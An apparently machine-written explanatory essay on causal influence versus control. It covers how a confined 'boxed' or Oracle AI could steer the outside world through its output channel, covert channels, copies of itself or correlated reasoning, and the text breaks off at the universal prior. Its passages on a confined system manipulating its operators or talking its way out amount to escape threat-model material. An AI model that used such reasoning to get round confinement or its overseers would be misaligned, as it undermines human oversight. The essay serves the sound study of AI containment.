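# Causal influence versus control: what a confined agent needs in order to steer the outside world

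## A confined agent, its channels and the basic concepts

A confined agent is a computer system whose only intended contact with the outside world, including the people who run it, is through a few specified inputs and outputs. Computer scientists have worked on confining programs since the early 1970s, at first to stop them leaking data. From the early 2000s, people worried about very capable artificial intelligence adopted the same idea, hoping to get useful work from a machine without letting it act freely. A confined agent still affects the outside world, because somebody reads its outputs. How far it can direct those effects is a harder question, and discussing it requires some terms from the study of causation and from information theory.

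Suppose a program runs on a computer in a locked room, with a keyboard, a printer and no network connection. Every morning one person, the operator, comes in and types one yes-or-no question. On Monday the question is whether the design for a footbridge will hold forty tonnes. The program runs for a while, then prints one word on a slip of paper. The operator takes the slip away and locks the door until Tuesday.

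The text of a question goes in and one word comes out. The operator sees the word but not the computation behind it, and may be able to check it only by redoing the engineering. The program receives even less information. It isn't told whether the operator believed the answer, whether the town built the bridge or whether the bridge stood, unless a later question mentions these things. For example, if Tuesday's question is whether the new footbridge needs a second coat of paint, the program can infer that there is a new footbridge.

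### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph shows the dependencies in a case like this as arrows between variables. A variable is anything that can take more than one value. An arrow from one variable to another means the first is a direct cause of the second, relative to the variables in the graph. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. In the locked room, one such path runs from Monday's question to Monday's answer, then to the operator's beliefs, the operator's actions, and the bridge. If what happens to the bridge affects what the operator asks on Tuesday, another arrow runs from the bridge to Tuesday's question. Each day's question is a separate variable, which keeps the graph free of loops, as the simplest version of the theory requires.

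Equations specify exactly what the arrows represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The flame equals the gas level (0 to 3) times the igniter (1 if someone has pressed it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times a variable for whether there is meat on the grill. With the gas at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the meat comes out well done. If someone forces the flame to low regardless of the gas and the igniter, we represent this by replacing the equation for the flame with Flame = 1 and leaving every other equation unchanged. The meat then comes out rare, and the gas level stays at 3.

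That operation is an intervention. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who shaped much of this theory, writes it as do(X = x), meaning "set X to the value x". On the graph, an intervention removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definition as the basis for causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards.

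X causally influences Y if setting X to a different value by intervention would change Y or its probabilities. The effects of an intervention spread only along the arrows leading out of X, so X can influence Y only if there is a directed path from X to Y. A path does not guarantee influence, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the example of a gene that codes for a protein and also suppresses a second gene that codes for the same protein. Two paths lead from the first gene to the protein, and if their effects cancel exactly, the protein is just as likely to be present whether or not the first gene is at work. When there is a path, one therefore needs the equations or the probabilities to know whether X influences Y.

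The standard example of the difference between observing and intervening goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in 1969. A fall in air pressure lowers the column of mercury in a barometer and, a little later, brings a storm. The graph has an arrow from pressure to mercury and another from pressure to storm, but none between mercury and storm. Someone who sees the column drop has good reason to expect bad weather, but someone who pushes it down by hand learns nothing about the weather.

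Suppose the pressure falls on 200 days in every 1,000. On those days the column drops nine times in ten and a storm comes nine times in ten, independently of each other. On the other 800 days each happens one time in ten, again independently. (The figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses them in an example with the same causal graph, about a woman whose potassium deficiency makes her both eat bananas and get migraines.) The column then drops on 180 + 80 = 260 days, and a storm follows on 162 + 8 = 170 of them. So if someone sees the column drop, the probability of a storm is about 65%, and if they see that it has not dropped, the probability is about 12%. But if someone sets the column by hand, the probability is 26% whichever way they set it, because that is how often storms come overall.

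| What happens to the column | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|
| Someone sees that it has dropped | 65% |
| Someone sees that it has not dropped | 12% |
| Someone pushes it down | 26% |
| Someone holds it up | 26% |

Woodward (2007), a philosopher of science, defines causation in terms of intervention. X causes Y if X and Y would be correlated under some possible intervention on X. The definition needs limits on what counts as an intervention. Lowering the air pressure across a whole region would lower the mercury in a barometer and bring on a storm, but that wouldn't be evidence that the mercury causes storms. The intervention must change X without also affecting Y by a route that bypasses X.

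The same test works in the locked room. If the bridges that get a "yes" tend to stand, part of the reason is that a sound design causes both the "yes" and the bridge's staying up, just as pressure affects both the mercury and the storm. To find out whether the slip itself makes any difference, we would have to replace the printed word with the result of a coin toss and see whether anything that happens afterwards changes.

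### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures how much one variable can convey about another, which a causal graph does not specify. The unit is the bit, the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Two bits distinguish four possibilities and three distinguish eight, so identifying one of eight equally likely possibilities takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

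Most choices are not between equally likely options, which is where entropy comes in. The entropy of a variable is the average amount of information one gains by learning its value. For a variable with two values, one of which has probability x, MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, writes it as

H₂(x) = x log₂(1/x) + (1 − x) log₂(1/(1 − x)).

If the program in the locked room prints "yes" on half of all days and "no" on the other half, with no pattern the operator could predict, each slip has an entropy of 1 bit. If it prints "yes" on nine days out of ten, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. A "no" then carries more than 3 bits, but it is too rare to bring the average up to 1 bit. A program that printed "yes" every day would have an entropy of zero, and the operator would learn nothing from collecting the slip.

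Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. It is the entropy of the second variable minus the average entropy that remains once the first is known. In the barometer example, storms come on 26% of days, so the entropy of the weather is about 0.83 bits. On the 26% of days when the mercury falls, the chance of a storm is 65% and the remaining entropy is 0.93 bits, so an observer who sees the fall is less certain about the weather than before. On the other 74% of days, the chance is 12% and the remaining entropy is 0.53 bits. The weighted average is 0.64 bits, so the mutual information between mercury and storm is 0.83 − 0.64 = 0.19 bits.

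Those 0.19 bits exist even though neither variable affects the other. Mutual information is also symmetric, a property the encyclopedia article *Mutual information* lists, so the storm and the mercury carry exactly the same amount of information about each other. Any statistical dependence makes the measure greater than zero, but it does not show which variable, if either, affects the other. If someone set the column each day by tossing a coin, the mutual information between column and storm would drop to zero, which would show that the column does not influence the storm. A related quantity, channel capacity, is the largest amount of information that a channel can reliably carry, regardless of what is actually sent through it.

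### Four kinds of confinement

The word "confinement" in this sense comes from the computer scientist Butler Lampson. His *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The threat was a dishonest human owner who used the program as a tool. The channels Lampson described included legitimate ones, such as the bill for the service, and covert ones, which were not meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the load of a shared machine. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking the covert channels required too many resources, he suggested limiting how much information they could carry.

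Lampson describes confinement as a constraint that people impose on a program while it runs, so the same program can be confined one day and free the next. We can therefore sort confined systems by their intended channels alone. The computer in the locked room has two, the keyboard and the printer, which allow four arrangements: both channels, only the keyboard, only the printer, or neither.

If the machine has neither a keyboard nor a printer, the program runs but nobody outside learns anything from it. The isolation is never physically complete, since the machine still warms the room, but no intended causal influence crosses the wall in either direction. Hardly anybody proposes this arrangement, because the machine would be of little use.

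A system with a keyboard but no printer is input-only. The operator could type in a newspaper every morning, and the program might build up a detailed picture of the town and its footbridges. But the program has no intended output channel, so this knowledge could affect the outside world only through an unintended one, if one exists.

A system with a printer but no keyboard is output-only. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a version of this in a 2009 talk, and the blog report *The leakproof singularity* (2009) records its rules. People would create artificial minds inside simulated worlds and observe them, proceeding slowly and giving them no external input. They would also allow "no red pills", a reference to the film *The Matrix*, in which a pill lets people leave a simulated world. The minds must not be able to tell how the observers react, because a very intelligent system might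 use those reactions to talk its way out. The simulation can still affect the outside world, because what observers see in it changes what they know and probably what they do next.

The locked room as first described has both channels, as does nearly every confined system that anyone has wanted to use. Restrictions can apply to either channel separately. Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, suggests limiting the output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so that each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits. He expects restricting the input to help less, arguing that a very intelligent system could infer a great deal from any question, and that the people asking could not tell how much they had revealed.

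This classification covers only what crosses the boundary while the program runs. Builders put much information into a system before then, through its code, the design of its simulated surroundings and any preloaded data. An output-only system may therefore start out knowing something about the people watching it.

### Where the Oracle came from

The best-known proposal for a system with both channels is the Oracle, a confined AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the fullest early treatment, *Thinking inside the box*, which the journal *Minds and Machines* had accepted by 2011. They were writing about a machine far more intelligent than its users, which nobody at the time knew how to build. An Oracle looked much less dangerous than the alternatives they had in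 mind, a "genie", which carries out its owner's wishes in the world, and a "sovereign", which acts on goals of its own.

Part of the case for an Oracle was that a system without manipulators cannot build anything. Armstrong counts it a definite achievement to remove every escape route that would need a factory. He also argues that a safe Oracle would be easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to put their own values into an autonomous system, but they could all accept the same description of a safe Oracle as one that stays in its box and answers accurately. That description is much shorter than a description of human values, so Armstrong roughly estimates that the Oracle is many orders of magnitude easier to specify, though he adds that nobody need take the estimate too literally.

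The argument is stronger for yes-or-no questions than for open ones. The question of whether a bridge will hold forty tonnes has one accurate answer that people of any politics can agree on. But there are many ways to answer how a town should spend its budget without saying anything false, and the different groups would disagree about which to choose. Armstrong concedes something similar when he notes that an Oracle could push human development in particular directions through the content of its answers. He also admits that "staying in" is hard to define, since waste heat has to be allowed out but other emissions do not.

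Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, identifies the output channel as the central difficulty. The designer wants a channel that carries information that matters to large events but that the system cannot use to manipulate its operators. As an example of a channel that might be safe, the entry describes a machine that reports only whether theorems chosen in advance have proofs in standard set theory. Its answers could be quite reliable, but according to the entry, there is no apparent way to use them to change the world decisively.

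## The difference between influencing an outcome and controlling it

A channel like the one Arbital describes would let a machine influence large events but not control them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett relied on the same distinction in arguments about free will. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), he writes that causation and control "are not the same thing", and gives ballistic trajectories and remote control as examples. A person who fires a rifle causes the bullet's whole flight but cannot change its course after it leaves the barrel. The operator of a guided missile can see it drifting off course and correct it until it hits.

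Earlier causes seem to fix everything a person does, and Dennett needed the distinction to explain how people could still control their own behaviour. In a reply to fellow philosopher Gregg Caruso, quoted in Philosophics' blog post *Moral Responsibility* (2022), he argues that your past does not control you, because to do so it would have to monitor feedback about your behaviour and adjust its interventions, and it can do neither.

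Four tests help to separate control from mere influence:

1. Influence: if someone intervened to change the agent's output, the outcome would change.
2. Knowledge: the agent can tell which output leads to which outcome.
3. Robustness: the outcome stays on target when circumstances vary.
4. Changed goal: if the agent had a different goal, the outcome would follow that goal instead.

An agent controls an outcome if it passes both the robustness test and the changed-goal test. To pass them, an agent normally needs influence and knowledge, though some decision theorists think correlation can sometimes replace a causal path.

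The psychologist William James illustrated robustness in 1890, in a passage reproduced on the website Living Control Systems. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet get no further than a card placed in the way, but Romeo will climb a wall between him and Juliet or find a way round it. The changed-goal test excludes agents that get what they want regardless of what they do. A program whose goal is for the sun to rise will succeed every morning, but the sun would still rise if the program's goal were permanent night.

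### A lottery, a thermostat and a letter

| System | Influence | Knowledge | Robustness | Changed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number generator that settles a lottery | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, through its wiring | Yes, within the furnace's range | Yes |
| Letter of instructions sent once | Yes, if the reader acts on it | Yes, if the writer knows the reader well enough | As far as the instructions and the reader can cope | Yes, if the reader is willing |

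Suppose a sealed machine generates six random digits every week, and whoever holds the matching ticket, one of a million, wins the lottery. The machine's influence on who wins could hardly be larger, because changing a single digit changes the winner. The digits carry log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits, of information about who wins, which is all the information there is. But the machine has no goal, and if we arbitrarily assign it the goal of making Alice win, she wins one draw in a million, like everybody else. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early paper on feedback in machines and animals, make a similar point about roulette, which people designed "precisely for purposelessness".

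Suppose a program with the goal of making Alice win now chooses the digits instead of the generator. If it doesn't know her ticket number, it does no better than chance. If it has a list of who holds which ticket, Alice wins every week, although the machine still prints six digits and they affect who wins exactly as much as before. If the organisers then reassign the tickets an hour before the draw and the program still has the old list, Alice's chances fall back to one in a million. If the machine is stuck on Alice's number, she wins every week without anything controlling the result, because she would also win if the program's goal were a win for Bob.

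A thermostat has much more control, though over a far less important outcome. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, describes a house where the thermostat setting goes up from 55°F to 65°F at 6 a.m., when it is 50°F outside. The furnace heats the room to the new temperature and then switches off and on to keep it there, even when the wind picks up or somebody opens a door. The thermostat doesn't understand heat, but wiring that turns the furnace on when the room is too cold is all the knowledge this job requires. Whoever sets the dial chooses the target, so that person also controls the temperature. *Control* (tsvibt, 2022), a forum post, calls this kind of arrangement criterial delegation, in which one thing sets the criterion that another applies.

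A thermostat controls the temperature it registers, which may differ from the temperature of the room. If it hangs near a roaring fire, according to the chapter, it can register 68°F while the study is uncomfortably cold. The chapter also retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap, which controlled the reading but not the temperature of the nitroglycerin.

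The letter is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose someone moves abroad in autumn and posts a single letter to the caretaker of their empty house to keep the pipes from freezing. They never hear back. If the letter asks the caretaker to turn on the heating on 1 December, and the first hard frost comes before then in three winters out of ten, the pipes survive in seven. If it asks for the heating to be turned on whenever the hall drops below 5°C, the pipes survive in all ten, as long as the caretaker obeys and the boiler works. If it asks the caretaker to do whatever keeps the pipes from freezing, they may survive even a broken boiler. In tsvibt's terms, this last version is goal delegation, because the writer gives the caretaker the outcome itself as a target.

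The writer could have asked for something else, such as leaving the windows open to air the house, and the caretaker would probably have done it. So a good letter to a competent and willing caretaker passes all four tests, even though only the caretaker receives feedback.

### Does control require feedback?

In Dennett's view, the writer loses control of the house as soon as they post the letter, just as the shooter loses control of the bullet. Engineers use the word "control" less consistently. Pearson's chapter uses "open-loop control" for any controller that doesn't measure what it controls. Another textbook chapter, *Introduction to Control Systems*, gives a toaster as an example and contrasts it with a driver who steers by looking at the road.

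Standard definitions also differ on whether control requires feedback. Electropedia's *control* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines control as purposeful action on a process to meet specified objectives, with no mention of feedback. Measurement and comparison with a reference value appear only in Electropedia's *closed-loop control* (2013). Its *open-loop control* (2013) requires only that some variables influence others according to the laws of the system, which, taken by itself, would cover the lottery machine. By contrast, *Control (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference for systems engineers, gives a 2010 definition from two international standards bodies that equates control with monitoring a system's output and correcting it.

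Pearson's chapter illustrates the disagreement with a simplified example of cruise control. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph to a car's speed, and each 1% of uphill gradient takes off 5 mph. To reach 65 mph, the open-loop controller opens the throttle 6.5 degrees and ignores the speedometer. The closed-loop controller opens the throttle 10 degrees for each mph that the car is below the desired speed.

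| Road | Speed with open-loop control | Speed with closed-loop control |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 65 mph | 64.4 mph |
| 1% climb | 60 mph | 64.3 mph |
| 2% climb | 55 mph | 64.3 mph |

On a level road the open-loop controller is the more accurate of the two: if the driver asks for 50 mph, the car does exactly 50. On hills it is much worse. It also relies on the engine behaving as the designer expected. If the engine responds 10% less to the throttle, the car goes 10% too slow. The controller can still reasonably be said to control the car's speed on flat roads with a predictable engine.

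Rosenblueth and colleagues take a position between the two camps. A snake strikes at a frog so quickly that nothing it sees after starting to move could change the movement. They count the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but add that an agent pursuing a goal needs some signals from the goal at some time. The snake gets these signals before it strikes.

On a still day at short range, a good marksman with a rifle hits whichever target they choose almost every time. They control where the bullet lands, even though nobody can steer it in flight. At long range, with a gusting wind and a moving target, they will often miss, and a guided missile would do better.

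We can therefore define control by how reliably the outcome follows the agent's goal, and treat feedback as a means of making it reliable. Feedback is often the best means available, though a result in information theory limits how much each bit of it can add. Feedback can also make the outcome less reliable. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that tracks a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard and overshoots by more each time until it misses the light altogether. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

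Another reason to leave feedback out of the definition of control is that some systems get none while they run, such as an output-only system with a printer but no keyboard. If the definition required feedback, such a system could never control anything outside, however reliably its printouts produced the results it aimed at. Whether it could do that depends on the system and its surroundings, so the definition shouldn't rule it out.

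Dennett's conclusion about the past doesn't need the feedback requirement, because the past has no goal for your behaviour to follow. The two definitions disagree only when somebody has a goal. Philosophy Now's *Just Deserts*, a review of a book by Dennett and Caruso, recounts Caruso's example of neuroscientists who put an implant in Elizabeth's brain to make her kill Donald. Suppose they walk away after installing it, but Elizabeth would kill Donald whatever obstacles came up, and would have killed someone else had they chosen a different victim. The reliability definition implies that they control what she does. A definition that requires monitoring and adjustment implies that they don't, which seems wrong. Dennett also replies that controlling people is very difficult outside philosophers' thought experiments. That may well be true, but it is a doubt about how reliable such an implant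 would be.

### Control without holding anything constant

*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) argues against a different account of control, suggested by causal graphs, in which controlling a variable simply means intervening on it. The paper links this account to another view it considers mistaken, common in engineering and biology, that a control system works by keeping some variable constant.

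Weinberger's main example is the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a spindle with two metal balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve. Weinberger points out that the governor couldn't work if it kept the engine at a constant speed, as many descriptions say it does. The angle of the arms depends on the engine's speed and sets the valve, so the engine can get more steam only by running more slowly. If a mill owner attaches another loom, the engine settles at a slightly lower speed with the valve further open.

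What the governor does achieve follows from the equation for the engine's speed ω:

I × (rate of change of ω) = P₁ − P

Here I is the rotational inertia, P₁ is the turning force from the steam and P is the opposing force from the looms. When the speed settles, the left side is zero, so P₁ = P whatever the load. The governor reliably matches the supply of steam to the demand for it, but only if the speed is free to change. If someone intervened to hold the speed fixed, the arms would stop moving and the steam would no longer respond to the load. Weinberger concludes that control can require not intervening on certain variables.

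Weinberger admits that the speed depends only weakly on the load, so "constant speed" is nearly accurate. Some accounts of control also avoid the problem. Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, describes control as actively keeping part of a system in a stable equilibrium against disturbances, and a speed can be stable without being the same for every load. But Weinberger's point affects how we should understand robustness, because a target can be a relationship between two variables, and staying on target then means changing when circumstances change. Blood pressure, for example, rises and falls over the day as the body's needs vary.

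Weinberger also shows that influence can depend on when we measure the outcome. If you widen the drain of a bath while the tap is running, more water flows out at first. Then the water level and pressure drop until the outflow again matches the inflow. Widening the drain therefore changes the outflow after a minute but not after ten, provided the bath has settled by then. Similarly, adding a lane to a busy motorway often fails to reduce congestion because easier driving attracts more drivers until the road fills up again.

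The governor fits the changed-goal test less neatly than a thermostat does. Nothing inside it represents a desired speed, and an engineer who wants a different speed has to adjust the device by hand. The governor is a proportional controller, like the closed-loop cruise control that settled at 64.4 mph rather than 65, so its correction is proportional to the current error. An integral controller also adds up past errors and can keep correcting until the speed is exactly right, but it has to keep track of its target internally to do this. Weinberger therefore thinks that integral controllers have a target in a sense that the governor does not. To apply the changed-goal test to any system, we need to know which part we would have to alter to give it a different goal, and in the governor that part is the mechanism itself.

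### Degrees of control

If control is a kind of reliability, it comes in degrees. Someone could object that influence and control then differ only in degree, so that the lottery machine has a tiny amount of control and the thermostat has a lot.

In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) measures an agent's degree of control over a goal by how often it achieves the goal across a well-chosen set of circumstances, where a plan that includes the goal helps to cause the behaviour each time. In one of Shepherd's examples, a poor baseball player called Frankie shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. He intended to hit one and his swing caused it, but he would almost always fail if the pitch or the arc of his swing were slightly different. In another, a darts player called Bill hits the bullseye 11 times in 100, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. Bill therefore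 has a little control over hitting the bullseye and a lot over hitting somewhere near it.

Control is therefore a matter of degree, but having more control is not the same as having more influence. In the earlier example, a program prints "yes" or "no" when the operator asks about a footbridge. Suppose the town builds the bridge 90% of the time after a "yes" and 20% of the time after a "no". Changing the word on the slip then shifts the probability of a bridge by 70 percentage points regardless of which program is running, but the amount of control depends on the program.

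| How the program chooses its word | Chance of a bridge if its goal is a bridge | Chance of a bridge if its goal is no bridge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the word that serves its goal | 90% | 20% | +70 points |
| Tosses a coin | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Has the effects of the two words mixed up | 20% | 90% | −70 points |

The slip's influence limits how closely the outcome can follow the program's goal, but a program can have any amount of control below that limit. The coin-tossing program has none, and neither does the lottery machine, since Alice's chances are the same whichever goal we assign to the machine.

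The objection is right that there is no natural threshold above which a success rate counts as control. The rate also depends on which circumstances we include. Shepherd describes an agent whose control over a goal is 0.8 across one set of circumstances, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third, and argues against averaging these figures because the average hides the reasons for the differences. The footbridge program might succeed nine times in ten with an operator who trusts it, but hardly ever with one who redoes the engineering.

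## Whether correlation can replace a causal path

All the control described so far has run along causal paths, such as the one from a printed slip through the operator to the bridge. Even without such a path, a confined agent's output may be correlated with something outside, and some philosophers think this can be enough for control.

The theory of causal graphs implies that it isn't. If no directed path runs from the agent's output A to an outside variable Y, then for every value a,

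P(Y | do(A = a)) = P(Y).

The strength of the correlation between A and Y appears nowhere in this equation.

### Shared random numbers and entangled particles

Suppose the lottery organisers generate a year's winning numbers in advance and load one copy of the list into the draw machine and another into a sealed computer with no printer. Every week a program in the sealed computer writes that week's six digits into its own memory. The mutual information between those digits and the winning number is the full 19.9 bits. But if the program writes Alice's number instead, the draw machine still produces the number on its own list, so the program can predict that Alice will lose but can't change the result.

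Pairs of entangled particles have correlations that no shared list could reproduce, and these don't help either. Suppose a sender and a receiver each take one photon of a suitably entangled pair and test whether it passes through a polarising filter. If the filters are at an angle θ to each other, the two results agree with probability cos²θ: always when the filters are parallel, half the time at 45° and never at right angles. By turning a filter, the sender therefore changes how often the results agree. But the receiver's photon passes with probability

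½ cos²θ + ½ sin²θ = ½

whatever the angle. The receiver sees the equivalent of a series of coin tosses and can discover the correlation only by comparing notes with the sender, which takes an ordinary message. Cubitt, Leung and colleagues (2010), in *Zero-error channel capacity and simulation assisted by non-local correlations*, call correlations with this property non-signalling: the probabilities of each party's results don't depend on what the other party does.

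Non-signalling correlations can sometimes improve a noisy channel that already exists. The known benefit is in zero-error communication, where the receiver must identify the message with certainty. Shared random numbers don't help even here. The code would have to work for every value of the numbers, so the two parties might as well pick one value in advance. Entanglement can help, and Cubitt and colleagues show how to construct channels where it does. One such channel has 24 input symbols, and a single use can convey at most five different messages without error, or six if the parties share entangled particles. The sender performs one of six measurements on one particle, depending on the message, and feeds the result into the channel. The noisy output leaves several possible inputs, and the receiver measures the other particle to find the correct one.

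Entanglement adds nothing if the channel can't already distinguish at least two messages with certainty. It also doesn't change the ordinary capacity of a classical channel, which allows an error rate that shrinks towards zero. If somebody cuts the channel, the particles convey no message. So a confined agent that shared entangled particles with someone outside might send slightly more information through a printer it already had, but the particles couldn't replace the printer.

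### A prisoner's dilemma between identical programs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith nevertheless believes that an agent can control events with which it has no causal interaction. His main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program, and it rests on these premises:

1. You are a deterministic AI system, so your initial state and your inputs settle everything you do. You want money for yourself and don't care about your copy.
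2. The authorities make a perfect copy of you and give both of you exactly the same inputs, down to the room, the whiteboard and the markers.
3. The two rooms are so far apart that not even light could carry news of one choice to the other room in time. Neither choice can cause the other.
4. Each of you must either send the other a million dollars (cooperate) or take a thousand dollars (defect).
5. You are free to choose in the sense that matters for making decisions, even though you are deterministic.

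| | Your copy cooperates | Your copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $1,000,000 | You get $0 |
| You defect | You get $1,001,000 | You get $1,000 |

Whatever your copy does, you get $1,000 more by defecting. But two identical deterministic programs with identical inputs must do the same thing, so you and your copy can't choose differently. That leaves a million dollars if you cooperate and a thousand if you defect. Carlsmith concludes that you should cooperate, and that for practical purposes you control what your copy does. If you want certain words to appear on your copy's whiteboard light years away, you can write them on your own whiteboard.

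One might object to the premise about freedom because, if the program is going to defect, "if it had cooperated, its copy would have cooperated too" starts from an impossibility, and anything follows from an impossibility. Carlsmith replies that the same is true of every choice in a deterministic world. In such a world, whether you will make a sandwich today is already settled, but you still have to decide.

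### What the decision theories recommend

Decision theorists disagree about the twins because they disagree about what "if I cooperate" should mean. Causal decision theory recommends the act that causes the best results on average. Your choice doesn't cause your copy's choice, so a causal decision theorist assigns the same probability to the copy's cooperating whether you cooperate or defect. If you are 99% sure that your copy will defect, cooperating yields an average of $10,000 and defecting yields $11,000. Defecting yields $1,000 more whatever probability you start with. Carlsmith objects that these are the wrong numbers to compare, because nobody who cooperates with a perfect copy should expect to get $10,000.

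Evidential decision theory recommends the act you would be happiest to learn you had performed. If you learn that you cooperated, you also learn that your copy did, which is much better news than learning that you both defected.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third approach. A functional decision theorist treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Both twins compute the same function, so a different output would change what both of them do. In the formulas below, V is the value of the outcome, E is its average, and a is the option under consideration.

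| Theory | What the agent maximises | Recommendation | Each twin gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | E(V given do(act = a)) | Defect | $1,000 |
| Evidential | E(V given act = a) | Cooperate | $1,000,000 |
| Functional | E(V given do(output of my decision function = a)) | Cooperate | $1,000,000 |

Carlsmith doesn't think the copy has to be perfect. Let q be the probability that its choice matches yours. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000q on average, and defecting is worth 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q). An evidential decision theorist therefore cooperates whenever q is above 0.5005, which requires only a very weak correlation.

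Such correlations can arise without deliberate copying. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents can resemble each other because they share an origin, as instances of one AI model do, or because they independently found similar solutions to a task. The paper studies idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. These agents treat what they do as evidence about what similar agents will do, which leads them to cooperate with a copy. The paper measures the similarity as mutual information between the agents' policies. Mutual information can be present when neither variable affects the other, as with the barometer and the storm.

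That is also why correlation can be a bad guide to action. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion get. The standard version of evidential decision theory says you shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. But refraining doesn't remove a lesion, any more than holding up the mercury in a barometer prevents a storm. Causal and functional decision theorists would smoke if they enjoyed it. Some versions of evidential decision theory also permit smoking, for instance because a person who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more.

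A functional decision theorist who cooperates with a twin and still smokes has to distinguish the twin from the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares do this with a relation they call subjunctive dependence, which exists when two physical systems compute the same function. Two working calculators will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, even if humans built one and aliens independently built the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a correlation, because one would still be pink if the other had been green. The lesion's link to smoking is also only a correlation, because the lesion doesn't compute anything about the smoker's decision.

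A good enough predictor can depend on an agent in the same way as a copy does. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expects the agent to also take a visible $1,000. She leaves before the agent chooses. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the closed box is already either full or empty. Evidential and functional decision theorists take only the closed box, which yields $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for taking both.

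In functional decision theory, an agent evaluates an option it won't choose by working out what would follow if a function had an output that it doesn't have. This is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent has a correct graph of what depends on the function's output, and they describe finding such a graph as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Researchers can test an arrow in an ordinary causal graph by setting a variable at random, but they can't test a logical dependency this way because they can't change the value of a sum.

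### Does the agent control its copy?

Replying to Carlsmith, Soares agrees that you should cooperate with your twin but disagrees that you control it. He argues that "you" refers to the program, which is running in two places. The program controls both bodies in the usual way, and neither body controls the other.

Outside thought experiments, he adds, two agents usually share only a small part of their reasoning. If he and Carlsmith sat across a table and noticed they were playing the same simple game, they might both do the same short calculation and choose the same move. If each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, the drawings would differ, because they would depend on everything the two of them don't share. Carlsmith found this a coherent way of talking and wasn't strongly attached to his own.

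The disagreement is partly about words, but the tests for control give different results for a single copy and for the program. If a fault makes one copy press the wrong button, the other copy is unaffected, so the faulty copy has no influence over it. If somebody gives one copy a new goal after the copying, the other still pursues the old one, so the single copy also fails the changed-goal test. But if a programmer changes the goal before the copying, both copies pursue the new goal. The program therefore passes the test through two ordinary causal paths, one in each room.

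A functional decision theorist could reply that a fault changes the act without changing the reasoning behind it, whereas an agent that is still deliberating can't separate its act from its reasoning. That is a good reason to cooperate with a copy, but it doesn't remove the need for a causal path. Suppose the printer in the locked room has broken, though the program has no way of knowing this. An engineering office in another town runs an identical copy of the program and asks it the same question about a footbridge of the same design. The office's copy will print whatever word the program in the locked room settles on, and the second town will act on it. But the whole effect on the second bridge comes through the office's printer. If that printer were broken too, the similarity between the copies would make no difference to either bridge.

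The dependence also makes a copy do what the agent does, which may not be what the agent wants. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent would do best by defecting while its copy cooperates, but it can't bring that about. A shared rule can allow the copies to act somewhat differently. For example, whichever copy finds itself wearing a red hat could defect, but every copy would have to be following the same rule. The match is also fragile, since a message that reaches only one copy may make their choices diverge.

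The agent cannot steer people who neither run its procedure nor predict its results. If a town council has never heard of the agent and decides whether to build a bridge by looking at the town's budget, the agent's reasoning makes no difference to the decision.

### Simulated agents and the universal prior

Another argument seems to give agents influence over people in a universe they have no contact with. It concerns the universal prior, a method of prediction that goes back to work by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1964. The method considers every possible computer program and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The weight of a string of data x is

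M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

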